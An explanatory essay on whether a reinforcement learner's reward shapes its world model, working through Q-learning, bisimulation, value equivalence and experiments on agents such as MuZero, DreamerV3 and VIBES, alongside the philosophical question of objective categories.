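# Do a reinforcement learner's needs shape its model of the world, and can there still be objective categories of objects?

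## What does it mean to say that a learner's needs shape its world model?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that covers learning by trial and error. A learner, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers train game-playing programs and robots this way, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how people and animals learn.

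A reinforcement learner receives far more detail than it can use. A robot's camera records every scratch on the floor, but to cross the room the robot has to ignore nearly all of them and treat many different scenes as the same. The differences it ignores appear to depend on what it is trying to get. This can easily lead to a much older philosophical idea, that categories like "cup" or "tree" reflect only the purposes of whoever does the sorting. Kaj Sotala (2019), in *Concept Safety*, a series of essays on AI alignment, makes the milder proposal that we can think of concepts and ontologies (inventories of what sorts of things there are) as tools for achieving our values. Since a tool can suit its material well or badly, this proposal leaves open how much the world determines which concepts work well.

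### The reinforcement learning loop

In the standard picture, time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes, partly because of the action, and the agent receives a reward and a new observation. For example, a cleaning robot might observe a camera image and a battery reading, and choose whether to vacuum, explore or drive to its charger. It gets +1 for each patch of dirt it vacuums up and −10 if its battery dies on the way to the charger.

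The robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does, given what it has observed. Its value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation, or from an action in that situation. Values and rewards often differ. Driving to the charger picks up no dirt, so it earns no immediate reward, but it is the best thing the robot can do when its battery is low.

Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, and corrects an entry after every step:

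Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how much of the error each update corrects, and the discount factor γ, usually a little under 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot's estimate for "low battery, drive to charger" starts at 0, the trip earns 0, and the best action after recharging is worth 8. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 8 − 0) = 3.6. If the robot keeps repeating the trip, the estimate climbs towards 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

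What the robot can learn depends on which situations it counts as the same state, s. If the table has no separate rows for a full and an empty battery, experience of both goes into one row, and the number there becomes a blend that is wrong for both.

This robot is model-free. It has values, but it cannot predict what the room will look like after it turns left. A model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions, and can compare plans by simulating them before it moves. If someone puts the charger in another room, a model-based robot that notices can work out new routes at once, while the model-free robot has to relearn its values over many trips. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes the two by whether the agent explicitly learns and uses a model of the environment. But Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement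 Learning*, say that the field struggles to define the two families precisely, though they grant that some precise definitions exist.

The term "world model" is even looser. Zhu notes that researchers use it for learned simulators, for programs that generate video, and for models that predict observations and actions together. For an agent deciding what to do, a useful definition of a world model is the information inside the agent that lets it predict what its actions will lead to. This information doesn't have to be a copy of anything. Zhu compares it to a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which has to capture what affects the forecast and can leave out the rest.

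### Why a learner has to group situations

Even a very poor camera, with 64 by 64 pixels that are each either black or white, can produce 2^4,096 different images, or about 10^1,233. A learner that looked at a million images a second for the whole age of the universe would see fewer than 10^24 of them. If every image were equally likely, it would almost certainly never see the same image twice, and a table with one row per image would stay almost entirely blank. Each extra pixel doubles the number of possible images. The mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked out much of the theory of sequential decisions in the 1950s, named this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

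The 2^4,096 possible images are far from equally likely. Most look like television static, which a camera in a kitchen will almost never produce. The environment therefore contains regularities that a learner can find without considering reward. The learner still needs to group images, because a flickering lamp or a one-pixel shift of the camera is enough to produce an image it has never seen.

So the learner needs a state representation, a summary of its situation that it can act on. This summary treats some different situations as the same. The representation is a function φ that takes the learner's history h (everything it has observed and done so far) and returns a shorter description z = φ(h). Zhu warns against confusing z, which the learner constructs, with the environment's underlying state, which changes by its own dynamics whether or not the learner describes it well.

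Two histories h and h′ belong to the same group when φ(h) = φ(h′). These groups form a partition, which means that each possible history belongs to exactly one group. A sharp partition is an idealisation for neural networks, because their summaries usually differ by degree. A category is a looser grouping of things or situations that an agent treats alike for some purpose. Categories can overlap, so one object may be both fuel and a seat.

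Even ten situations can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, so something has to narrow the choice, and reward is only one candidate. Sensors rule out some partitions, since a robot without a microphone cannot sort rooms by their sound. The designer may rule out others by hand, and regularities in the input may narrow the choice more.

What will not do it is predictive accuracy on the agent's own terms. Zhu gives the case of a representation that maps every history to the same constant. It allows a perfect forecast of its own next value, and it is useless. Engineers therefore ask for more, for instance that the agent can rebuild the camera image from the summary, or predict rewards from it. A representation is control sufficient, in Zhu's definition, if an agent that uses only the summary can do as well as one that has the full history. (Value equivalence applies a related idea to whole world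 models, counting two as equal if they give the same value calculations for a chosen set of policies and value functions.)

Control sufficiency is defined in terms of reward. The cleaning robot can leave the colour of the wallpaper out of its summary without losing reward, unless it starts being rewarded for a task that depends on that colour, such as choosing matching curtains. If the agent also has to reconstruct the image, it needs to keep the colour whether or not the colour ever affects its reward.

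### Needs, goals and reward signals

A need here is whatever a learner's reward makes it pursue, such as food, warmth or winning a game. A goal is a particular target, such as reaching this charger. The reward signal is only the stream of numbers. These are easy to confuse, and confusing them sometimes causes problems. For example, a designer who wants a program to win at chess but rewards it for capturing pieces may get a program that captures pieces and loses. The designer's goal was winning, but the program's need is to capture pieces, so we would expect its categories to depend on what matters for capturing.

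With animals nobody writes the reward down, so a theory has to supply it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* defines primary reward as the approximate ability of an outcome to restore the body's internal equilibrium. The idea descends from the drive-reduction theory of the psychologist Clark Hull. As *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets it out, a need is a deviation of the body's internal state from its set point, a drive links that need to behaviour, and a reward is the fall in drive that an outcome brings about. If H is the internal state and D(H) the drive, then

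r = D(H before) − D(H after)

Suppose the drive is the distance from a set point of 100 units of some nutrient. An animal at 70 that eats 20 units goes from a drive of 30 to a drive of 10, for a reward of 20. An animal already at 100 that eats the same meal ends up 20 over, for a reward of −20. An animal that learned only from such rewards would have reason to track its hunger as well as the food, and to treat the same object differently as its hunger changed.

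Some goals may be impossible to express as a reward signal. The reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. Abel and colleagues, relying on a proof by Michael Bowling and others, point out that this works only if the agent's preferences satisfy five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires the agent to either prefer one of any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast, or rank them equally. Someone who finds the two incomparable has preferences that no reward function of the usual kind can capture. Results about reward-driven learners therefore apply to people only to the extent that people's goals can be expressed as reward, and it is unclear how far they can.

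### Three claims about a log

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives everyday examples of how a person's goals determine which differences matter. A person trying to cross a busy road should keep track of the crossing and the pedestrian signal. A person trying to hail a taxi needs to know which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. Someone walking to the park can treat every route as equivalent, but if she also wants a coffee, she needs to distinguish the routes that pass her café from those that don't.

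All of this is hard to dispute, but Amir and colleagues also hold that for living agents there is typically no ground-truth state representation, because the right one depends on the agent's goal at that moment. They were inspired by Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we call various objects cups because they all serve our purpose of drinking, and that nothing about them is fundamentally "similar". That is a much bigger claim than the one about coffee, as the example of a fallen log in a forest helps to show.

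One meaning, the selection claim, is that a learner's needs determine which of the available distinctions it keeps. A cold hiker sorts fallen logs into dry and damp because she wants a fire. A tired hiker looking for a seat sorts them by height and by whether they roll. Each could have drawn the other's distinction but had no reason to. The cold hiker might define "dry" as less than a fifth water by weight. Her need for warmth explains why she uses this distinction, and even why she sets the threshold at a fifth, if that is roughly where logs start to burn well. But whether a log is dry depends only on its water content. The log stays dry after she has warmed up, and anyone with an oven and scales can check it. So the selection claim can be true of a category whose definition doesn't refer to anyone's needs.

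According to the content claim, the learner's needs are part of the definition of what belongs to a category. "Seat" looks like a category of this sort. To decide whether a log is a seat, we need to know who would sit on it as well as its measurements, since a log that suits an adult may be too high for a toddler. Similarly, whether the log is a habitat for a beetle depends on what the beetle needs. Yet a learner can still be wrong about what belongs to these categories. Whether a log will hold a hiker at a height where she can rest depends on physical facts about the log and her body, and she may misjudge it if the wood is rotten.

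The no-objectivity claim is that no category is better than another except relative to someone's needs. The example of seats doesn't establish this. Even if "seat", "fuel" and "habitat" all depend on needs, "wood" might not. If we know that an object is wood, we can predict that it will burn when dry, probably float, and rot in the damp. The category "things within three metres of the path" seems to support no such predictions. Philosophers call a category a natural kind if they think it reflects the structure of the world and not only the classifier's interests. A defender of the no-objectivity claim can answer that predictions about burning and rotting matter only to creatures with a use for them, so "wood" is merely useful to a great many creatures. The disagreement is then about whether usefulness to nearly everyone amounts to objectivity, and more examples won't settle that.

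Dharmakīrti's example of the cups combines two claims. The first, that a cup is something one can drink from, is a content claim. The second, that nothing fundamentally similar unites the cups, is closer to a no-objectivity claim, and it doesn't follow from the first. Cups hold water and sieves don't, whether or not anyone is thirsty. Similarly, there may be no ground-truth representation of the road, in the sense of a single summary that is best for every purpose, even though every distinction in every summary is a fact about the road.

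Experiments test the selection claim most directly, since a researcher can change a learner's reward and see which distinctions it keeps. Results that support the selection claim may not support the no-objectivity claim, because evidence favours a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the cleaning robot stops tracking the colour of the wallpaper because colour doesn't affect its reward. We would expect this of any learner with limited memory, whether all categories are matters of convenience or there is an objective division of colours that the robot has no use for. The result is therefore barely evidence for or against the no-objectivity claim. Comparing learners could provide stronger evidence. If agents with very different rewards in the same environment formed unrelated categories, that would give the no-objectivity claim some support. If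 they kept forming the same categories, that would be some evidence against it, unless the agreement merely came from needs, senses or memory limits that they all shared.

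## Why does a learner with limited capacity keep only what its reward requires?

If the cleaning robot's reward never depends on the wallpaper, its summary of the room can leave the wallpaper out. It is harder to say in general which differences a learner can ignore, because two situations can give the same reward now and lead to very different rewards later. A robot with a nearly flat battery gets no reward in the next second whether it stands beside its charger or at the far end of the house, but treating these as the same situation would be a bad mistake. State abstraction means grouping situations that a learner can safely treat alike.

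### When two situations can count as one

The standard test is bisimulation, which came to reinforcement learning from the theory of concurrent computer processes. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, state it for environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Two states s and t can share a group if, for every action a,

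r(s, a) = r(t, a), and

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every group C.

Here P(C | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in s, leads to some state in group C. So the two states must give equal rewards and be equally likely to lead to any given group. It doesn't matter which member of the group they lead to.

Applying the definition requires groups to check against, so we build them by repeated splitting. We start with every state in one group and split it wherever members differ in reward. Then we split any group whose members differ in their chances of reaching the new groups, and repeat until nothing more splits. The result is the coarsest partition that passes the test. The computation grows with the cube of the number of states, so a robot with a camera could never run this procedure on its raw images. The procedure is more useful as a standard for judging summaries.

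A learner that knows only a state's group can earn as much reward as one that knows the exact state. With one step left to act, two states in the same group have equal values because their rewards are equal. With two steps left, their values are still equal, because their rewards are equal and they lead to groups with equal values. The same argument works for any number of steps.

### Eight kinds of berry

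Consider a learner that meets one berry at a time and can eat it or leave it. Each berry is ripe or unripe, red or green, and round or long, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is equally likely to come next, whatever the learner does. If the learner needs nourishment, eating a ripe berry earns a reward of +1, eating an unripe one earns −1, and leaving a berry earns 0.

All eight kinds of berry start in one group. Eating gives a reward of +1 for four of them and −1 for the other four, so the group splits into ripe and unripe. Whichever group the current berry is in, the next berry is ripe with probability 1/2, so neither group splits again. The learner needs only these two groups and can ignore colour and shape.

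Suppose the learner needs dye instead. It can boil the berry, which earns +1 if the berry is red and −1 if it is green. It again needs two groups, but now they are red and green. Knowing only whether a berry is ripe would be useless, because half of the ripe berries are red and half are green.

A learner with both needs might eat a berry's flesh and boil its skin. It can do either, both or neither, and the best choice differs for each combination of ripeness and colour, so it needs to sort berries into four groups.

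| Need | Groups the learner has to keep apart | Kinds in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Nourishment | ripe; unripe | 4 |
| Dye | red; green | 4 |
| Both | ripe red; ripe green; unripe red; unripe green | 2 |

This example illustrates the selection claim. The learners keep different distinctions, but they don't disagree about any berry. Applying both divisions at once gives the four groups.

A learner may also need a feature that doesn't directly affect its reward. Suppose that round berries grow on better bushes, so that the next berry is ripe with probability 3/4 after a round one and 1/4 after a long one. The nourishment learner's procedure now splits its groups further, ending with four, because ripe round berries and ripe long berries have different chances of leading to a ripe berry. If the learner can choose between staying at a bush and walking on, it needs to notice shape to eat well.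 The more the parts of an environment affect one another, the less a learner can ignore, even if its need is very simple.

One weakness of the example is that it starts with features we already have words for. There are 127 ways to divide eight kinds into two groups, and for each we can write a reward that requires exactly that division. For instance, a learner could earn +1 for eating any berry with an odd number of the features ripe, red and round. It would need to distinguish these berries from the rest, and no single feature would help. Bisimulation treats this division just like the division into ripe and unripe. If "odd" berries are a bad category, we need another theory to explain why.

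### Looser ways to merge

Bisimulation is often too strict to be useful. Ferns and colleagues give the case of two states with slightly different chances of reaching a third, which pays a very small reward. It would be safe to merge the two, but the exact test forbids it. They therefore replace the test with a distance:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ c₁ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c₂ D(s, t, a) ]

D measures how far apart the results of action a are in the two states, and the constants c₁ and c₂ set how much each difference counts. States at distance zero are bisimilar, but a learner can also merge states that are close. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) argue for approximate merging because an exact test finds nothing to merge when no two situations are exactly alike.

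Bisimulation also requires rewards to match at every step, but a learner may need only their discounted total. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, 9 units of food now and 10 units one step later are both worth 9, even though the two situations aren't bisimilar. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) contains an example in which four states merge into two without changing any values, although the merger violates the bisimulation condition. It also proves that if the best achievable value of each action differs by at most ε within every group of merged states, choosing actions by group loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value. With γ = 0.9 that is 200ε, so the guarantee can be quite weak for a far-sighted learner.

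The coarsest option is to group situations by the best action. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this gives the smallest problem that still contains the optimal policy. Suppose the learner with both needs must choose between eating a berry and boiling it. A ripe red berry is equally good for either, so the learner can treat it like a ripe green one and eat it. It then needs three groups (eat, boil and leave) instead of four. But if dye later becomes twice as valuable, it will have to learn which of its "eat" berries are red. It also had to know the best actions before it could form the groups. According to the same paper, there may be no single best abstraction, because the choice depends on the agent's broader objectives and resources.

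### Value equivalence

A model-based learner has to decide what to predict as well as which situations to merge. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a model needs to be right only about the calculations that the learner will use it for. The calculation in question is the Bellman operator. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, it is

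T_π v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where the average is over the actions a that the policy might take in s and the states s′ that might follow. The operator turns a guess about how good each state is into a better one by looking one step ahead. Take the nourishment learner with the policy of eating ripe berries and leaving the rest, and let shape have no effect on the next berry. With γ = 0.9 and an initial guess of 0 everywhere, one application gives 1 for a ripe berry and 0 for an unripe one. A second gives 1.45 and 0.45. Further applications approach the true values of the policy, 5.5 and 4.5.

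A model consists of predicted rewards and predicted probabilities for the next state. Let Π be a set of policies and V a set of functions. Two models are value equivalent with respect to Π and V if their Bellman operators give the same result for every policy in Π and every function in V.

A model can pass this test and still be badly wrong. For example, a model might get the rewards right but predict that every future berry will be either ripe, red and round or unripe, green and long, with equal probability. It never predicts the other six of the eight kinds, and it links colour to ripeness when the two are independent. But if V contains only functions that depend on ripeness, the model only needs to predict that half of the berries are ripe, so the nourishment learner can plan perfectly with it.

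Adding functions to V makes the test harder to pass. The model still passes with a function that depends only on colour, because it correctly predicts that half the berries are red. It fails with a function that equals 1 for ripe red berries and 0 for the rest, because it predicts such berries half the time and they come up a quarter of the time. With eight kinds and two actions, a model makes 16 predictions about the next berry, and each consists of eight probabilities that sum to one, which leaves 16 × 7 = 112 free numbers. A new function fixes one more number in each prediction, unless it is a weighted sum of a constant and the functions already in V. After seven functions that each fix a new number, only the true probabilities remain.

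Policies matter in a similar way. If Π contains only the policy of eating every berry, nothing constrains the model's predictions about what happens when the learner leaves a berry uneaten. Grimm and colleagues prove a general bound that depends on the number of independent policies times the number of independent functions, so adding to either set restricts the model more when the other set is larger.

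The true model passes for every choice of Π and V. If V contains every possible function and Π every policy, it is the only model that passes, and a learner that can't represent it has no acceptable model. So value equivalence doesn't support the idea that one model is better than another only relative to someone's needs, since the true model serves every need. But the theory takes the list of states as given, so it singles out a true account of how states follow one another, not a true way of dividing the world into states.

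In practice a learner has one or a few rewards, and its value functions are only a small subset of all possible functions. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) give the example of a maze with one goal in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. The optimal values there depend only on distance to the goal, so they don't determine which of several equally distant squares a move leads to. A richer set of goals can remove the ambiguity.

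In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) therefore drop the arbitrary functions and require only that the model give the right value function for each policy. Even when the test covers every policy, many models may pass it, and the best policy in any of those models is also best in the environment. In a grid of four rooms, one such model allowed diagonal moves that the real grid didn't, but the errors cancelled out and all the values were right.

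They also prove that if a feature makes no difference to the value of any policy in Π, a model can assign it any dynamics. But if Π includes the policy of eating only red berries, colour affects that policy's value, even for a learner with no use for dye. So what a model can leave out depends on which policies the learner considers as well as on its reward.

### Why the usual training goal can waste capacity

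Engineers usually train a model to make the observed transitions as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. With unlimited capacity and data, this method would eventually produce the true model. Grimm and colleagues prove that when capacity is limited, it can fail to find a value-equivalent model even if the learner can represent one.

Suppose that a berry has the same colour as the one before it 99% of the time and the same ripeness 75% of the time, and that the model can track only one feature from berry to berry. Tracking colour removes about 0.92 bits of uncertainty per berry, and tracking ripeness removes about 0.19, so maximum likelihood favours colour. The nourishment learner ends up predicting colour very well, although it has no use for colour, and its forecast for ripeness stays at one half. A model that tracked ripeness would have been value equivalent for its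 purposes.

Grimm and colleagues collected data with random actions, trained models of restricted size by both methods, and tested the resulting policies in the real environment. The tasks included moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models produced better policies, and in the first two tasks their advantage was largest when the models were most restricted.

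Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolate the effect more cleanly. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six matter for this task. The other six include a colour and the positions of two distractors. They added noise to the predictions of otherwise perfect models. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the one with its errors on irrelevant numbers reached the goal 97% of the time, while the one with most of its noise on relevant numbers reached it 37% of the time. When they changed the task so that the colour determined which goal was safe, the ranking of models with equal total error reversed. The world was the same in both tasks, so which errors mattered depended on the task as well as the world.

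### From value-aware learning to MuZero and after

*Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski, 2017) called it "an overkill" to fit a model by its probabilities alone, because this ignores the decision problem. The paper's method, value-aware model learning, compares the average value of the next state under the learned model with its average under the true one. It penalises the model for the largest difference across a set of possible value functions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), errors about features that are irrelevant to every function in the set are not penalised. A later version uses the learner's current value estimate instead of searching for the worst case.

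The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero turns the board or screen into a hidden state, predicts how that state will change under different sequences of moves, and searches among them. It is trained to match its predicted rewards, values and choices of move to better estimates from play and search. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen, so the agent can learn whatever internal rules make its planning accurate. MuZero reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go, and the best results of its time on a set of Atari games.

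Value equivalence came later as an explanation of why this works. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under a mild smoothness assumption, reducing MuZero's training error also lowers an upper limit on its model's error about the value of the current policy. When they also trained MuZero on the values of its past policies, its performance improved slightly across 57 Atari games.

But training on the principle doesn't guarantee a model that satisfies it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model's errors grew quickly as it predicted further ahead, even for MuZero's own policy, and that it estimated the value of unfamiliar policies poorly. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based* (2022) reports that value-aware losses had brought little practical gain in deep learning despite the theory behind them. It proposes to weight ordinary prediction errors by how steeply the estimated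 value changes with each part of the state. *VPFlow* (2026) still uses the principle. It trains an agent to reach many different goals, and counts two states as equivalent for a given goal if they have the same value for reaching it.

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that many developers of video-generating world models have forgotten this work and judge their models by how realistic the video looks. They say that a model's fidelity is well defined only relative to a set of policies and value functions. This seems right for a model meant to guide decisions, at least when the model is imperfect, because we can't rank two models that each get something wrong without saying which errors matter.

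### What would make a learner discard the rest

All of these results allow a learner to discard what doesn't affect its reward, but they don't imply that it will. The true model is always among the value-equivalent ones, so a learner with plenty of memory could track the shape of every berry and earn just as much reward. We need some further pressure to explain why a learner would discard such details.

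Limited capacity is the most obvious reason for a learner to drop distinctions that its reward doesn't require. If a learner that needs only nourishment can store one bit about each berry, it will get less food if it stores anything other than ripeness. Tighter limits can also force out distinctions that the reward does require. Suppose a learner that needs both food and dye earns or loses 1 for food but only 0.1 for dye. Knowing ripeness is then worth 0.5 per berry on average, and knowing colour is worth 0.05. If the learner can store only one bit, it should keep ripeness, which leaves it without a category that serves its need for dye.

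In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) treat limited capacity as the normal condition of an agent in a complicated environment. They imagine an agent that faces many problems at once, where the reward from the nth problem is at most 1/n. A value-equivalent model would have to cover all of them, but a limited agent does better to learn the first few thoroughly and give up on the rest. Their algorithm looks for the simplest model that keeps the loss within a chosen limit, or for the best model within a given capacity.

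A cost of storage has a similar effect even when there is room to spare. If each bit costs the learner 0.02 per berry, it should keep ripeness and colour and drop shape. If the cost rises to 0.1, it should drop colour too. Shape goes at any cost above zero, as long as it affects neither the reward nor the next berry. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, works out a general version, in which the agent minimises

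information stored + β × distortion

where distortion measures how much the merging of situations could disturb value calculations. A low β gives a few coarse groups, and a high β gives finer ones. If the agent allows no distortion and uses sharp groups, the method recovers bisimulation.

Limited experience, like limited storage, favors having fewer groups, but this effect weakens as the learner gains experience. After eating 80 berries, a learner with eight groups has tried each about ten times, while one with two groups has tried each about 40 times and has much steadier estimates. Rosas proves a bound on a learner's value error that adds the error from incomplete learning to the error from merging. He suggests that the learner start with coarse groups and refine them once its learning error has fallen to the size of its merging error. He compares this to infants, who seem to learn to stay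 upright before they refine how they walk. In small test problems, the method came close to the best possible performance with much less information about states and actions. But even with more experience, the nourishment learner in the original example would have no reason to separate round berries from long ones, because that split wouldn't reduce its merging error.

The remaining condition is that the learner has no other training signal. If a robot with limited capacity also has to reconstruct its camera image, it may use capacity on the wallpaper and leave out something that affects reward. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) shows in controlled environments that reconstruction, memory and inference over time can each add variables that a reward signal would not have added to the model.

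Having reward as the only training signal isn't enough to make a learner discard what its reward doesn't require. A neural network begins with random connections, which usually carry some information about colour into its summary whether or not colour is useful. Training on reward alone won't remove that information if there is spare capacity and no penalty for storing it, though it does nothing to preserve it. So the prediction that a learner will keep only what its reward requires is strongest when reward is the only signal and either capacity is tight or storage is penalised. Interpreting experiments on trained agents therefore requires checking whether these conditions held.

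Engineers often have good reason to break the last condition. A reward that arrives once at the end of a long game carries very little information about what happened along the way, and a learner can get far more information by predicting what it will see next. *What model does MuZero learn?* also raises the possibility that other training signals may help a model generalise when data are scarce, because they make it learn more than its values require.

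## Do trained agents in fact discard what their rewards do not need?

Many trained agents don't meet the conditions for discarding what their rewards don't need. Dreamer, a family of agents with learned world models, trains its model to reconstruct each image as well as to predict reward, then learns to act by practising inside the model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which presented the second version, reports tests of each signal's contribution on 55 Atari games. When the researchers stopped the image signal from shaping the model's summary of its inputs, scores fell in 51 games. When they stopped the reward signal instead, scores fell in 22 games, rose in 15 and stayed level in 18. The images therefore seem to have shaped the summary this agent acted on more than the reward did.

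### Keeping the scenery

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, examined what such summaries contain. A simulated robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a tap, and the background of each episode was one of 88 indoor scenes irrelevant to the task. After training, for each frame, the researchers found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar summaries and measured how often the backgrounds matched. The rate would be about 1% if the summaries contained no information about the background. It was about 41% for DreamerV3. For their own agent, VIBES, which learns from reward and from predicting its own next summary without redrawing anything, it was 8% with the cube and 6% with the tap.

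So VIBES discarded most but not all of the scenery, and DreamerV3 kept a lot of it. Keeping it did not measurably harm DreamerV3's performance on these two tasks, perhaps because DreamerV3 had about three times as many adjustable parameters as VIBES. In six other tasks, where videos played behind the robot while its colour and the camera angle changed, VIBES averaged 701 points and DreamerV3 averaged 277. When Freed and colleagues gave VIBES an image-redrawing signal and kept the rest of its design, its average fell to 417, although it improved on one of the six tasks.

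According to Freed and colleagues, the pressure to discard information in VIBES comes from a bottleneck that limits how much the summary can carry. We would expect this from the theory of limited capacity. The training signal itself doesn't penalise a summary for holding too much. Freed and colleagues also warn that an agent may need information for its next task that it discarded for this one, and would then have to relearn its summary.

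In a task where a jointed arm reaches for a target, VIBES gave similar summaries to situations that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target together. The same movements work at every angle, and the agent grouped these situations together even though a full physical description would distinguish them by the arm's absolute angle.

### How many variables a reward can teach

Vakalis built an environment where she knew exactly what a model should keep. Four slowly changing variables determine part of a small image, and a much more conspicuous distractor fills the rest. A model in the style of DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct the images and to predict a target computed from the four variables.

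She tests what the model has learned by freezing it and training a probe, a simple separate program that predicts the four variables from the model's summary. The probe's score, R², is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. Such a probe scores about 0.85 when applied to the images themselves, so the information was available to the model.

When the target was a single value, a weighted sum of the four variables, the probe recovered the four with an R² of only 0.10. When the target specified all four, R² rose to 0.765. The model trained on the single value still learned something about the weighted sum, which the probe recovered with an R² of 0.487. Its score on the four variables was bound to be low, because if they vary independently and equally, even a perfect record of the sum would score only 0.25 on all four. When Vakalis tied the reward to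 the distractor instead, the probe recovered the distractor with an R² of 0.874. The model learned roughly what its value target required and little else about the four variables.

These two conditions also differed in how the model encoded and predicted its target, so Vakalis ran a cleaner test in which she varied only what she calls the supervision rank. This is the number of independent quantities that the model has to predict. If L is the list of variables and the target is Y = UᵀL, where U holds the weights, then

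supervision rank = rank(Uᵀ Σ U)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the variables. For example, let two of the variables be the distance to food and the distance to water. A target equal to their sum has rank one. If the model also has to predict their difference, the rank is two, because the sum and the difference together determine both distances. Asking for twice the sum adds nothing, and the rank stays at one.

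As the rank of the targets rose from one to four, so did the number of variables that the probe could recover above a fixed threshold. Giving a rank-one target more weight didn't add a second variable, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect. Averaged over three runs, the count was the same when the targets went through the part of the model that predicts value. The training loss is a single number in all of these cases, so the number of recoverable variables depends on how many independent predictions go into that loss.

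An agent with one simple need may therefore end up tracking a blend of variables that people would name separately, such as "food plus water", with no record of either one alone. This is a case of value equivalence with a very small set of value functions. But a single reward can supply more than one independent quantity. Vakalis points out that a nonlinear reward can depend on several variables in different ways in different situations, and that her count is exact only for the linear targets she constructed.

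### When reward has nothing left to add

Vakalis's most important qualification is that her count covers only what the model hasn't already learned in some other way. In another environment, she made the four variables visible enough that a small network could predict each of them from a single image with an R² of about 0.998. She then compared models with no value target, one value target, and the full set. All three kept all four variables, because they had already learned them by redrawing the images and didn't need the reward for that. The model with one value target also earned at least 90% as much reward as the model with the full set in every paired run.

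A model can also remember or infer things that its reward does not require. In one of her environments, a cue appeared early and then vanished, and the model remembered it for a while whatever its training target was. In another, a model trained without any reward found a hidden constant that, like friction, showed up only in how things moved over time.

However, a model may fail to learn a variable that could be worked out from its training signal. In an exploratory experiment, a different hidden constant could be worked out from the observations with an R² of 0.81, but probes couldn't recover it from any of five models trained to predict their next observation. One of the models did carry a weak trace of it. Knowing the constant would have reduced their training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added the constant itself as a training target, one run learned it, with an R² of 0.78.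 A second run only memorised its training episodes until she increased the target's weight tenfold. Similarly, in the first environment, the four variables were in the image all along, but the distractor dominated the task of redrawing it.

So reward shapes a model most when it is the only signal that can identify a variable, or when representing that variable would barely help with the agent's other training objectives. For example, a cleaning robot trained to reconstruct its camera images might still miss a faint sheen that marks a sticky patch of floor, unless it loses reward for getting stuck. This limits the selection claim quite a lot, because if an agent also learns to predict what it sees, its needs may determine only which of the less conspicuous distinctions its model includes.

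Chance also plays a part. Vakalis trained twenty models with the same design, data and schedule, near the point where one variable was just becoming learnable. Nine of them learned it well enough for the probe to pass its threshold.

Distractors can also cause a model to lose information that its task requires. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) describes a model that receives a query specifying what to look for. As the distractors became harder, the probe score for task-relevant physical quantities fell by 0.005 for this model and by an average of 0.497 for the comparison models.

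### Errors that matter to a planner

When an agent plans with an imperfect model, its success depends heavily on which variables the model gets wrong. After finding very different success rates for two models with nearly equal total error, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison across 55 models of the same key-and-door world. The rank correlation with success was only −0.25 for total error, but −0.84 for error on the variables that affect the decision. A correlation of −1 would mean that more error always went with less success. In the version of the task where a colour determines which goal is safe, noise on the colour reduced a model's success from 97% to 82%, while the same amount of noise on another variable left success at 97%.

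This is strong evidence about which errors hurt but weaker evidence about what training discards, because Wang and colleagues made 48 of the 55 models by adding noise to perfect predictions. Only the other seven had learned from data, and neither measure of error ranked those seven reliably.

Discarding irrelevant variables can also make a learned model perform worse. With all variables weighted equally in training, the model reached the goal 75% of the time. Giving more weight to the relevant variables reduced this to 35%, and dropping the irrelevant ones reduced it to 4%, even though that model had the lowest error on the relevant variables. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its imagined futures drifting away from anything it had met in training. Irrelevant details may therefore help a model indirectly, by keeping its imagined situations close to real ones.

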